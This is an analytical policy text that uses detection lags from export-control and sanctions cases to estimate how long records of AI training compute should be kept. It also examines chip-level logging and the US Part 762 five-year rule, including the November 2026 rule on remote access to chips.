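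Export controls restrict where certain goods and software may go, while sanctions restrict dealings with listed countries, companies and people. Cases under these laws are the closest available evidence of how long compute violations might go undetected, because no authority appears to have publicly penalized anyone for breaking a rule on training compute. The time to detection matters more than the time to a penalty, because an authority that already suspects a company can order it to stop deleting records. Until then, the evidence survives only if the company's ordinary retention period is long enough.

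### Eleven cases

The table gives times in months from the first known violation. The first sign is the earliest known date on which an authority, legislator or journalist raised the matter, or the company looked into it or disclosed it.

| Case | Violations | First dated sign | Public charge or penalty | How it surfaced | Detection lag (months) | Time to charge or penalty (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
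| SAP: software and cloud services to Iran | Jan 2010–Sep 2017 | Sep 2017 | Apr 2021 | Self-disclosure | 92 | 135 |
| ZTE: telecom equipment to Iran | Jan 2010–Jan 2016 | Mar 2012 | Mar 2017 | Press | 26 | 86 |
| Cadence: chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | Feb 2015–Apr 2021 | Feb 2021 | Jul 2025 | Subpoena (trigger not public) | 72 | 125 |
| Extreme Networks: network equipment to a Russian missile maker | Mar 2018–Mar 2022 | Apr 2022 | Oct 2026 | Whistleblower, then a journalist | 49 | 103 |
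| Seagate: disk drives to Huawei | Aug 2020–Sep 2021 | May 2021 | Apr 2023 | Open sales, then a senator's questions | 9 | 32 |
| Bosch: sensors and software to Huawei | Sep 2020–Sep 2024 | Not public | Jun 2026 | Self-disclosure | Unknown | 69 |
| Greg Lui: AI servers to China | 2023–2024 | Not public | Oct 2026 | Not public | Unknown | About 39 |
| Janford Realtor: AI chips to China | Sep 2023–Nov 2025 | Not public | Nov 2025 | Not public | Unknown | 26 |
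| Super Micro-related: AI servers to China | Oct 2023–2025 | Aug 2025 | Mar 2026 | Company audit, then a government inspection | 22 | 29 |
| Hao Global: AI chips to China | Oct 2024–May 2025 | Not public | Dec 2025 | Not public | Unknown | 14 |
| TSMC: AI chips that reached Huawei | Start not public; ended Oct 2024 | Oct 2024 | None by Apr 2025 | Teardown | Unknown | None |

Some of these dates are more precise than others. BIS, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave nearly exact dates for Seagate's 429 violations, and the law firm Thompson Hine (2023) gives the date of the $300 million penalty. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) gives only the years of Lui's shipments, so the table counts from mid-2023. Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025, but the Justice Department didn't announce the plea until December,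 according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The dates for SAP, ZTE and Cadence come from their agreements with the US government, a Reuters investigation of ZTE, and Cadence's statements to investors.

Several of the AI chip cases still rest on allegations. In the Super Micro case, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself.

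The six known detection lags are 9, 22, 26, 49, 72 and 92 months, with a median of 37.5. The ten known times to a charge or penalty range from 14 to 135 months, with a median of 54. In the six cases with both figures, the charge or penalty came a median of four years after the first sign.

Courts may need the evidence for even longer. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw, who pleaded not guilty, is due in court in May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). That is about three and a half years after the alleged scheme began.

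### When does a company know?

The date of the first sign of a violation is often debatable. The Russian subsidiary of Extreme Networks, a North Carolina company, sold equipment to a missile manufacturer. According to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026), a whistleblower reported part of the misconduct in April 2022, and the company investigated. In October 2022 a journalist contacted the company with more information, and the company told the Justice Department days before the article appeared.

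But the company had reason to be suspicious much earlier. Mr. Sanctions' *Extreme Networks Settles with OFAC for $1,529,685 for Apparent Violations* (2026) summarizes the findings of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office. Extreme asked its distributor for the customer's website in October and November 2020, and both times the distributor sent the missile maker's website. When Extreme questioned this, the distributor called it a mistake, and Extreme approved the orders.

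| Possible first sign at Extreme Networks | Months after March 2018 |
|---|---|
| Distributor sends the missile maker's website, October 2020 | 31 |
| Whistleblower report, April 2022 | 49 |
| Company tells the Justice Department, October 2022 | 55 |

OFAC counted nine violations by Extreme, one for each purchase order. All nine orders named a false customer, but seven also gave the missile maker's email addresses or its Moscow office address. Extreme's compliance team had screened all nine without recognizing the real buyer. Anyone who reread those seven orders years later could see the contradiction, provided the company had kept them.

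The Super Micro case has a similar problem with dates. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts the start of the scheme around October 2023. Freifeld puts it around 2024, which could shorten the lag by three months or more. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that the company's compliance team also stopped some shipments as the buyer's orders grew, but it doesn't date these holds. The August 2025 audit is therefore only the earliest sign with a public date.

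That audit did not expose the scheme. The auditors counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real machines had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Many security cameras record over their footage after a few weeks. Prosecutors had this footage by March, so somebody probably saved it early.

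The median lag rises from 37.5 to 40.5 months if it is measured to the dates when the government had reason to investigate Extreme (October 2022) and Super Micro (December 2025). The Justice Department's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* gives no date for Bosch's self-disclosure, but Bosch may have stopped selling in September 2024 because it had discovered the problem. If so, its lag was 48 months, and adding it to the original six lags would raise the median to 48 months. The sample therefore suggests a typical lag of three to four years, although a few more cases could easily change that.

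Violations can also go undetected for a long time without much concealment. The Justice Department found that Bosch's compliance staff were ill-equipped to interpret the rule that covered its sales, and that the company missed several warnings from other firms. A developer that overlooked part of its training compute could unknowingly repeat the mistake for just as long.

### Outsiders often noticed first

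Few of the investigations whose origins are public began with an inspector reading stored records. A Reuters investigation exposed ZTE's violations. Seagate told investors in September 2020 that it saw no need for a license to keep supplying Huawei, so there were public signs of the sales eight months before a US senator asked about them. The research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC chip inside. Huawei was already delivering that processor in autumn 2023, so the chip's use may have taken a year or more to come to light.

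Violations sometimes came to light after a routine question. An employee of Universities Space Research Association, a NASA contractor, illegally sold software to a Chinese university and used an intermediary to hide the sale. The employee confessed after NASA asked about software license sales and the contractor investigated, according to Legal Newsline. The employee also fabricated evidence of having checked the buyer, according to the Justice Department's *In re Universities Space Research Association*. Original emails and sales records could help investigators expose this kind of forgery.

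In these cases, outsiders raised suspicions that records helped to prove. Inspectors of AI compute may also depend on outsiders, since few inspectors could search every operator's logs continuously. If so, a retention period has to allow for the time a journalist, rival or unhappy employee takes to speak up.

In nearly all the cases with a known first sign, the violations were still going on when it appeared or had ended no more than about a month earlier. The table measures from the first violation, so some of the relevant records were newer than its figures suggest. Extreme's purchase orders ran from September 2018 to September 2021, so when the whistleblower came forward in April 2022, the oldest order was 43 months old and the newest was seven. If the company had kept its orders for one year, investigators would still have found the last ones in the scheme.

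A forbidden training run might last three months and never happen again. Once the operator deleted the records of that run, investigators would have no newer violation to find.

### The cases that are missing

The largest gap in this evidence is the violations nobody has found. The table can't include them because they have no detection date, and some may never be found. Leaving them out makes the typical lag look shorter than it is.

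Self-disclosure also affects which violations become public. In 2024 the Justice Department declined to prosecute MilliporeSigma, where an employee had taken part in diverting biochemical products. It was the first time the department had declined to prosecute a company under its updated national-security enforcement policy. Under that policy, companies that promptly disclose, cooperate and fix the problem can presume they will avoid prosecution, according to JD Supra. Bosch later benefited from a similar policy. These policies encourage companies to report violations they find themselves, but we can learn little from those cases about how long violations stay hidden at companies that don't report them.

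Old cases are also missing because authorities rarely pursue violations they can no longer penalize. A violation discovered after its limitation period may therefore leave no public record. Extreme agreed to pause the limitation period while prosecutors investigated, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

Recent cases have the opposite problem, because violations with long lags have not had time to surface. Statisticians call this right truncation. The US first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so by early December 2026 no violation of those controls could be more than about 50 months old. A chip violation that took as long to surface as Cadence's would come to light in October 2028 at the earliest, and one that took as long as SAP's would come to light in June 2030 at the earliest.

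The error can be large. Suppose smugglers start 100 schemes a year, half of which surface after one year and half after six. Four years after the controls begin, every known scheme will have taken one year to surface. A researcher would report a median of one year, with no evidence that half of all schemes take six.

In the table, the four AI chip cases with charges took a median of 27.5 months from first violation to public charge, while the six older or broader cases took a median of 94.5 months to a penalty or settlement. Truncation probably explains much of this difference, because recent violations that take longer to surface are not yet in the data. Another likely reason is that US authorities have recently been looking harder for smuggled chips. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts four federal cases filed in the year to October 2026.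 The two groups are also not strictly comparable, because a prosecutor can bring charges well before a company would agree to a settlement.

In an extreme example from Taiwan, prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia began shipping B300 systems only in 2025, so the charges could not have come much more than a year after the alleged violations.

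Other biases make the sample's lags too long. Measuring from the first violation gives every long scheme its longest possible lag. Prosecutors favor large cases, and schemes grow larger the longer they run. Authorities often settle small violations with a warning letter that attracts little notice. Cadence, SAP and ZTE are also in the table partly because they are well known. The undetected cases and the truncation seem more important, so the typical lag is probably longer than the sample's three to four years, but eleven chosen cases are not enough to establish that.

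The sample shows that violations can take four to eight years to come to light, even at large companies with compliance departments. Three of the six known lags were longer than four years. The sample can't be used to estimate the share of all violations that come to light within any given period.

### Would a compute violation surface sooner?

Smuggled chips leave a trail that a training run does not. Servers pass through customs and warehouses, and shippers create invoices and bills of lading. Lui's company received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms in ten months, according to the indictment that Kovar describes. An inspector who visits the declared address two years later can still find that a smuggled server is gone or that someone has replaced it with a dummy, whereas a forbidden training run leaves the chips where they should be.

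Even so, missing chips are hard to spot. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's export records give cumulative shipments, so they don't show what a site contains today. Checks on rented computing are even less developed. Avellar and Grunewald class audits of the capacity that cloud providers sell as a novel method that nobody currently uses to verify export controls.

Renting also lets a chip's user change without the chip crossing a border. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies in the US had leased or sold advanced AI chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). If a tenant sublets a leased chip, the owner may not know who is using it or what they are running.

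The SAP case is the closest match in the table and has the longest detection lag. SAP's customers downloaded software and used US-based cloud services from Iran, often without any physical shipment. SAP could have checked users' locations from their internet addresses, and its own auditors had warned for years that it wasn't doing so. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that companies can hold useful logs for a long time without checking them.

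Once a model is released, however, users test it, rivals study it, and researchers estimate how much compute it took. The Huawei processor was similarly open to inspection, since any buyer could take it apart. A small company that released a model as capable as the leading labs' best would face questions within days.

Those questions would expose only large violations. A teardown can identify the company that made a chip, but a model's answers do not reveal how many operations went into training it. A model slightly over the EU threshold will probably look the same as one slightly under it. To tell them apart, an outsider would need the parameter and token counts, which the leading labs seldom publish.

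Employees may be a better source. A large training run usually involves many engineers, and people in the industry often change jobs. The report that exposed Extreme's sales came the month after its Russian subsidiary closed, although that may be a coincidence. Staff at a cloud provider are less likely to report a violation, because a customer who rents through a shell company looks like any other customer to them.

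Compute violations therefore seem likely to fall into two groups, one discovered much sooner than the other. A developer that releases a model far beyond its declared compute might face an inquiry within a year or two, perhaps within months. An internal model, a run split among shell companies or a modest under-report could take as long to discover as the Extreme or Cadence cases, or never be discovered. Old compute records would matter most for this slower group, since there may be no public model to prompt an earlier inquiry.

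## How can a minimum retention period be calculated?

The minimum retention period is the time from the first day of a training run to the day an inspector obtains the records. This is about a year and a half if the model's release quickly raises suspicion, and six and a half years or more if the violation takes as long to surface as the slower export-control cases. A regulator also has to decide how many violations it is willing to miss because they surface late, and when the records are no longer worth the cost of keeping them.

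### Adding up the stages

The record from the first day of a run has to last the longest. If the retention period starts when the operator creates the record, it must cover four stages:

**R = L + G + S + A**

L is the length of the run, G is the release gap, S is the time from release to the first suspicion, and A is the time the inspector needs to obtain the record. The cases below are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

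| Stage | Short case (months) | Long case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Run length (L) | 3 | 9 |
| Release gap (G) | 1 | 7 |
| Release to suspicion (S) | 12 | 56 |
| Obtaining the record (A) | 1 | 6 |
| **Period needed, counted from the first day** | **17** | **78** |
| Period needed, counted from the end of the run | 14 | 69 |

The short case assumes a training run as long as Llama 3's, a release gap like GPT-5.5's and an inquiry a year after release. The long case assumes a run near Epoch AI's economic limit on run length, GPT-4's release gap and Cadence's 72-month detection lag. The times for obtaining the record are guesses.

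Cadence's 72 months are counted from the first violation, not from release. Adding all 72 to the run length and release gap would count 16 months twice, so the table uses 56. The table also assumes that the violation begins on the first day of the run. If the rule is a compute threshold, the violation may not begin until the run crosses it, perhaps on the last day. The 72 months would then start up to nine months later, raising the total to as much as 87 months. For a model that is never released, G and S become a single period from the end of the run to the first suspicion.

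The time between release and suspicion accounts for 44 of the 61 extra months in the longer case. Better data on detection would therefore change the answer much more than better data on run lengths.

Counting from the end of the run, rather than from the creation of each record, shortens the stated period by the length of the run, but the first day's record is kept just as long. In the short case, suppose a regulator correctly works out that 14 months after the end of the three-month run is enough, but the law counts those 14 months from the creation of each record. By month 17, when the inspector would obtain the records, the operator has deleted all of them. A period of 15.5 months from creation would save only the records from the second half of the run.

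A period that starts at the end of the run also needs less revision. If three-month runs double in length over two years, as the trend implies, a period that starts when a record is created will have to be three months longer to give the same protection.

### From one lag to many

A regulator could estimate, for each possible retention period, how many violations would be discovered only after the records had been deleted. It could instead base the period on the longest known delay in discovering a violation, but then a single unusual case would determine the rule for everyone.

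The simplest model assumes that an undiscovered violation has the same chance of coming to light every month, however old it is. Detection lags then follow an exponential distribution. If their mean is m, and the retention period R starts at the violation, the share of violations that surface after the operator has deleted the records is:

**share lost = e^(−R/m)**

The table shows this share for two values of m. The last column keeps the overall mean lag at three years but splits violations into two equal groups, with mean lags of one and five years. All figures are illustrative.

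| Retention period | Mean of 3 years | Mean of 4.5 years | Two groups, overall mean of 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 85% | 89% | 76% |
| 1 year | 72% | 80% | 59% |
| 2 years | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 5 years | 19% | 33% | 19% |
| 10 years | 4% | 11% | 7% |

A mean of three years is a round number and probably low. The six known lags in the export-control and sanctions cases have a mean of 45 months and a median of 37.5 months. An exponential distribution with that median has a mean of 54 months, or four and a half years.

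The formula can also be solved for the retention period. To lose no more than a given share, the regulator needs a period of m × ln(1/share). With a mean of three years, that is 6.9 years for a 10% loss and nine years for a 5% loss.

These figures assume that the inspector obtains the records as soon as suspicion arises. Suppose instead that a nine-month run crosses a threshold on its last day and the inspector needs six months to get the records. Keeping the records for five years from the run's first day then covers lags of up to 45 months, and the share lost rises from 19% to 29%.

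Economists have used the same constant-chance assumption to study price-fixing cartels. Harrington and Wei estimate in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that a cartel has a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both, which corresponds to an average life of almost six years. But they show that, under this simple model, data on discovered cartels can't be used to estimate how many cartels are never discovered, which could be almost none or almost all of them.

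The loss curve has the same limitation, because it covers only violations that are eventually discovered. If half of all forbidden runs are never discovered and the mean lag is three years, even a ten-year retention period would preserve useful evidence for only about 48% of all forbidden runs.

### If the slow cases are slower

The chance of discovering a violation in a training run seems unlikely to stay constant over time, because conspicuous violations would surface much sooner than hidden ones. *Assessing the impacts of time to detection distribution assumptions on detection probability* (2016) describes the same problem in bird surveys. When some birds are easier to detect than others, the overall detection rate falls over time, because the birds still uncounted are mostly the ones that are hard to detect.

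In the table's two-group column, the loss after five years of retention is 19%, the same as for a single group with the same mean. By then, nearly all the remaining violations belong to the slow group, so another five years reduces the loss only to 7%, compared with 4% for the single group.

The tail of detection lags could be even longer. *Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) studied how long a large company should watch for known signs of cyberattacks, such as malicious internet addresses and files. The times between sightings followed a power law, with fitted exponents between 0.6 and 1.2. If detection lags had a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.7, doubling the retention period would cut the share lost by only 38%, however long the period already was. If lags were instead exponential with a mean of three years, going from five years to ten would cut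 it by 81%. These sightings are a loose analogy for compute violations, but they show that a long tail can occur in real security data.

Six known lags are too few to tell these curves apart. Right truncation would also bias an estimate from recent cases downward. Suppose the true mean is 36 months and a researcher studies violations that all began 50 months ago. About 75% will have surfaced, with an average lag of 19 months. Using that average, the researcher would expect a five-year period to lose 5% of violations, but it would lose 19%.

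Epidemiologists face this problem when they estimate incubation periods during an outbreak. Charniga, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases*, recommend correcting for truncation by dividing the probability of each observed delay by the probability of seeing any delay before the data end. They also recommend fitting several distributions and comparing them. *Truncating the Exponential with a Uniform Distribution* (2020) reports that ignoring truncation overstated the hazard rate by 29% in an application to insolvencies.

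### How long a chip should keep its own log

With the weight snapshots that Shavit proposed, there is a further complication: a chip may have no record of a run it took part in, because it takes snapshots at random moments. If it takes an average of f snapshots a day and works on the run throughout a window of W days, the probability that it holds at least one is:

**1 − e^(−fW)**

At Shavit's rate of 0.1 snapshots a day, this is 95% for a 30-day window but only 50% for seven days.

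Shavit uses this probability to work out how many randomly chosen chips an inspector must examine in each monitoring period, the time within which the inspector wants to catch a finished run. For a run that lasts one monitoring period and uses a share q of the operator's chips, the number needed to catch it with probability p is:

**chips to inspect = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fW)))**

Suppose the run uses 1% of the chips and the inspector wants a 90% chance of catching it. The inspector must examine 242 chips if each chip keeps 30 days of hashes, or 457 if each chip overwrites its hashes after seven days. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could find a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide. If those chips kept only seven days of hashes, it would take roughly 440 inspectors.

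Even these figures assume that the inspector arrives just as the run ends. Shavit's equation relies on the hashes staying on the chip afterward, but a rolling buffer may overwrite them. Four days after the end, a seven-day buffer covers only the last three days of the run, and the chance of finding a hash from the run is 26%. After a week, the buffer holds no hashes from the run.

A longer buffer would need little memory. At 32 bytes per hash, a common size, ten years of hashes would take up about 12 kilobytes on each chip.

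The later hashes also matter more. Shavit notes that snapshots from before the run crosses the threshold are not incriminating, because the developer could have stopped there. Early allocation records do matter, because an inspector has to add up the computation from the first day.

Honest operators also need complete allocation records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data center accounts for its chips' activities to show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. If the operator deletes a month of records, that month's chip-hours become unexplained, and 10,000 H100s can cross the EU threshold in a month.

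### When to delete

Keeping a record longer always preserves some chance of using it, so the loss curve alone can never justify deletion. Once costs are included, the record should be deleted when the expected value of keeping it for another month falls below that month's storage, security and privacy costs.

Let v be the chance that the record belongs to a violation that will eventually surface, V the value of having the record when it does, and c the monthly cost of keeping it. With exponential lags, the chance of needing the record in a given month is about v × e^(−t/m) / m, where t is the record's age and m is in months. The value and the cost are equal when:

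**t = m × ln(vV / (mc))**

For example, suppose the mean lag is 36 months, the chance that a violation eventually surfaces is one in a thousand, and the record is worth $10 million if one does. If the record costs $20 a month to keep, the operator should delete it after about 95 months. At $200 a month, that falls to about 12 months, and at $300 the record is not worth keeping. These inputs are invented, but they show how sensitive the rule is to cost, since a tenfold increase shortens retention by almost seven years.

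Tostes and colleagues solved a similar problem with real data. They compared the daily cost of watching for a sign of attack with the cost of missing a sighting. When a miss cost 10,000 times as much as a day of watching, the best monitoring period was 248 days, and at 100,000 times it was 500 days. Below about 2,000 times, watching was not worthwhile. Their data covered only 724 days, so they could not have found a best period longer than that.

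The monthly test can lead an operator to delete a record too soon. Before a model is released, outsiders have little reason to suspect anything, so the record's expected value for the next month may be close to zero even though it could be valuable a year later. The operator should therefore delete the record only if keeping it for any longer period would cost more in total than it is worth.

The costs and risks of keeping records also change over time. *R2D2* (2023), which deals with large data stores, weighs the cost of storage, maintenance and privacy requests against the cost of rebuilding a deleted dataset from another copy. An operator that keeps only hourly power averages cannot rebuild the detailed readings from them. *Privacy Guidelines for Internet of Things* (2017) notes that longer retention gives attackers more time. The harm from leaking an allocation log probably falls once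 competitors know about the model, but medical details in a prompt may remain sensitive for decades.

Storage prices and run lengths are the easiest inputs to estimate. The mean lag for compute violations is unknown, as are the chance of a violation and the value of proving one. The value of proof includes deterring other violations, and it may fall as other evidence disappears. For example, *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* points out that the AI Act's ten-year rule for documents does not require anyone to keep the model itself running.

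The chance of a violation also varies greatly between customers. Ten H100s at 50% utilization would need about 64 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, so a customer that small matters only as part of a larger group. Baker and colleagues suggest a comparable exemption for inference data, under which owners of small amounts could simply declare that they comply.

With so many unknowns, the stopping rule cannot produce a reliable number of years. It is more useful for comparing how long to keep different records of the same run, because the chance of a violation is the same for all of them and cancels out. For example, if detailed telemetry is as useful as a billing record but costs ten times as much to keep, and the mean lag is three years, the rule implies deleting the telemetry almost seven years earlier, provided both are worth keeping at first.

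## What does the five-year rule in US export controls require?

US export controls require companies to keep records of an export for five years after the shipment, or after certain later events, such as a resale the company knows about. The rule works well for records of sales and shipments. It generally does not cover records of how a chip was used after it arrived, although a rule issued in November 2026 may extend it to some of these records.

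### When the five years start

The retention rule is section 762.6 of the Export Administration Regulations. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, the text in force in August 2026, the five years run from the latest of these events:

1. The export of the item from the United States, or the supply of financing, transport or another service to a user who may be developing weapons of mass destruction.
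2. Any known reexport (a shipment from one foreign country to another), in-country transfer (a change of user or use within a foreign country), transshipment or diversion of the item.
3. Any other termination of the transaction, in writing or otherwise.
4. For records about foreign boycotts, the day the company received the boycott request.

The five years run from the latest date, so a later event can lengthen the period. If a company exports a server in March 2027 and knows that the buyer moved it to another country in June 2029, the company must keep the records until June 2034 instead of March 2032. The third event is vague because Part 762 does not define termination. If a sale includes three years of technical support, the transaction might end at delivery or when the support runs out.

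Under the second event, a diversion restarts the five-year period only if the exporter knows about it. Suppose the buyer secretly sends the server to China in March 2030. An exporter that never finds out may delete its records in March 2032. One that finds out in 2031 must keep them until March 2035, since the five years run from the diversion, not its discovery. One that finds out in 2033 may have already deleted them. The required period is therefore shortest for the best-hidden schemes, where investigators are likely to need the records latest. Exporters still can't safely ignore signs of diversion, because the regulations elsewhere define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable.

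Section 762.6 also bans companies from destroying records that BIS or any other government agency has requested, unless the agency agrees in writing. The request can be informal, such as a phone call from an investigator, and the ban applies even after the five years are over.

### Why usage records mostly fall outside

Section 762.2 lists the records that companies must keep, including export control documents, contracts, correspondence, notes, books of account and financial records. For exported firearms, the list also includes the serial number, make, model and caliber. It has no similar entry for AI chips, and it doesn't mention usage logs or a data center's inventory of installed chips.

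The list ends with a catch-all for other records about the types of transactions that Part 762 covers. Usage logs fall under it if renting out a chip is such a transaction, but for years BIS held that it was not. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. So an exporter had to keep the invoice for a server, but Part 762 generally did not require the server's operator to keep the log of who used it.

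Some records of the sale itself are also exempt, including warranty and inspection certificates. A warranty certificate could help an investigator learn where a chip ended up. Companies must keep warranty certificates for certain firearms if they issue them to a foreign address, but they don't have to keep those for chips.

An old provision on Libya requires records closer to what a compute inspector would want. Companies that export certain items there under a Treasury license must record where the buyer intends to use each item, who else may have temporary access to it, and when it is used up, destroyed or sent elsewhere. BIS has therefore required exporters to keep records on an item throughout its working life, though only for one country and a narrow set of goods.

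Part 762 requires a company to keep the original of each covered record or a complete and accurate copy, and a copying system must record every change, who made it and when. If telemetry were covered, an operator could probably not replace one-second readings with hourly averages. Archives of digital images must let BIS find a transaction's records by party, country or document number, but they need not be searchable by serial number, so an investigator holding a smuggled GPU might struggle to find the record of its sale.

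### What approved data centers have to report

BIS has asked for usage records from one group of operators. In October 2024 it created the Data Center Validated End User program, which lets foreign data centers that the US government has vetted receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. Data centers in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, cannot join. Under the original terms in the Federal Register (2024), each approved data center reports to BIS twice a year and includes, as appropriate:

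- its current inventory of the chips and other items it received under the program
- when each item arrived and who received it
- a description of how it is using its computing power
- a list of current customers, with a description of what each one uses

The data center must also let US officials review its records, on site if they ask. Applicants submit a plan for logging and monitoring, and another that describes how much compute each end use needs.

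These reports give the chip count for the compute formula but perhaps not the active seconds or the utilization, because a description of use doesn't have to include logs. The report on January to June is also not due until July 15, three and a half months after a run that ended in March.

The October 2024 rule requires exporters to keep their program records under Part 762, but it sets no separate period for the data center's own usage records. Part 762 applies to anyone abroad whom the regulations require to keep records, so its five-year period seems to cover usage records too. But the period starts from events such as the chip's export, which suits usage records poorly. If the latest such event is an export in March 2027, the operator could delete a customer list from January 2032 after only two months.

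The five-year rule was likely to affect few operators, since BIS expected about ten applications. BIS updated the program in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule). It has since rescinded that framework, so the current terms may differ.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. Under its new section 744.24, anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The requirement doesn't apply to chips for commercial recommender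 systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 doing 16-bit operations, that is 989 × 16, or 15,824. CustomsMobile reproduces BIS's instruction to license applicants to add up the TPP of every chip. On manufacturers' peak speeds, the threshold works out as follows:

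| Nvidia chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 759 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 334 |

These are small clusters by current standards. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips through Norway* (Morales, 2026) describes a deal between the British cloud company Nscale and Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance. Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of 72 million, six times the threshold. Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. An allocation log that gave only the renter's name would not show ByteDance's involvement either, so an inspector would also need records of who owns each customer.

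The threshold applies to computing capacity, regardless of how long the customer has it. At 50% utilization, a cluster just under the limit would need about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. A Chinese company could therefore rent such a cluster and train a model with that much compute within a year, without the data center needing a license. To check compliance, an inspector needs to know which chips served which customer on each date, but not how heavily the chips were used. The inspector may need this information from several sites, because the rule adds together the capacity of data centers that are networked to work as one.

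BIS also covers changes of use. If a data center starts supplying significant computing power to such a company years after the chips arrived, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. A known in-country transfer restarts the five years, so an operator that knowingly makes the change would apparently have to keep its records of those chips for another five. (The 2021 edition of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762—Recordkeeping* did not include in-country transfers among the starting events. BIS added them in September 2022.) The rental also seems to become a regulated transaction, which could bring its allocation records within the catch-all.

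It is less clear whether the five-year rule covers logs for customers that stay below the threshold. Their rentals still need no license, so the old exclusion of cloud services probably still applies to the logs. But an honest operator would need those logs to show that a Chinese customer never had more than 758 H100s.

Data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to these companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Counted from the rule's effective date of November 19, 2026, the deadline is February 17, 2027. An inspector might later want to know what such a data center was doing on the effective date, but a 90-day activity log, the default at Amazon and Microsoft in 2025, would lose that day's entries around the deadline.

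The rule also amends Part 762, but it probably doesn't change the five-year period, since neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions a new one. The amendment more likely updates references to license exceptions. In August 2026, section 762.2 still referred to three exceptions from the AI Diffusion Rule, and the new rule removes several of the Diffusion Rule's exceptions but keeps one of the three, for chip manufacturing. BIS may also have added references to the new license and reporting duties, which would extend the five-year rule to more records. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster expects the threshold to be a key issue.

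### One chip from 2027 to 2036

Suppose a US company exports a B200 to a data center in Norway, and the operator rents it to several customers before selling it. The table shows how long the exporter must keep its records, assuming the transaction does not end later.

| Date | Event | If the exporter knows of each event | If the exporter knows only of the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Export to Norway | March 1, 2032 | March 1, 2032 |
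| 2027–2029 | Rental to two European companies in turn | March 1, 2032 | March 1, 2032 |
| January 1, 2030 | Operator adds the chip to a cluster above the threshold and rents it to a Chinese company | January 1, 2035 | March 1, 2032 |
| September 1, 2031 | Resale to a buyer in another country | September 1, 2036 | March 1, 2032 |

An exporter that doesn't hear about the Chinese rental or the resale may delete its records six months after the resale. If the resale was illegal, the limitation period would give US authorities five years, until September 2036, to bring a case. The exporter's records, which link the chip to its first buyer, could be missing for the last four and a half of those years.

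Part 762 sets no retention period for the logs of the two European rentals. If one of those customers used the chip in a training run that broke a compute rule, the exporter's invoice would show only that the chip had gone to Norway.

### Five years or ten?

Export-control violations have a five-year limitation period under the general federal statutes. Sanctions violations had the same period until April 24, 2024, when Congress doubled it to ten years for violations of the two main sanctions laws, as OFAC explains in the background to its record rule. OFAC (2025) then extended the retention period for sanctions records to match.

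| Area and dates | Limitation period | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | 5 years | 5 years from the latest starting event |
| Sanctions, before April 24, 2024 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Sanctions, April 2024 to March 2025 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Sanctions, since March 2025 | 10 years | 10 years |

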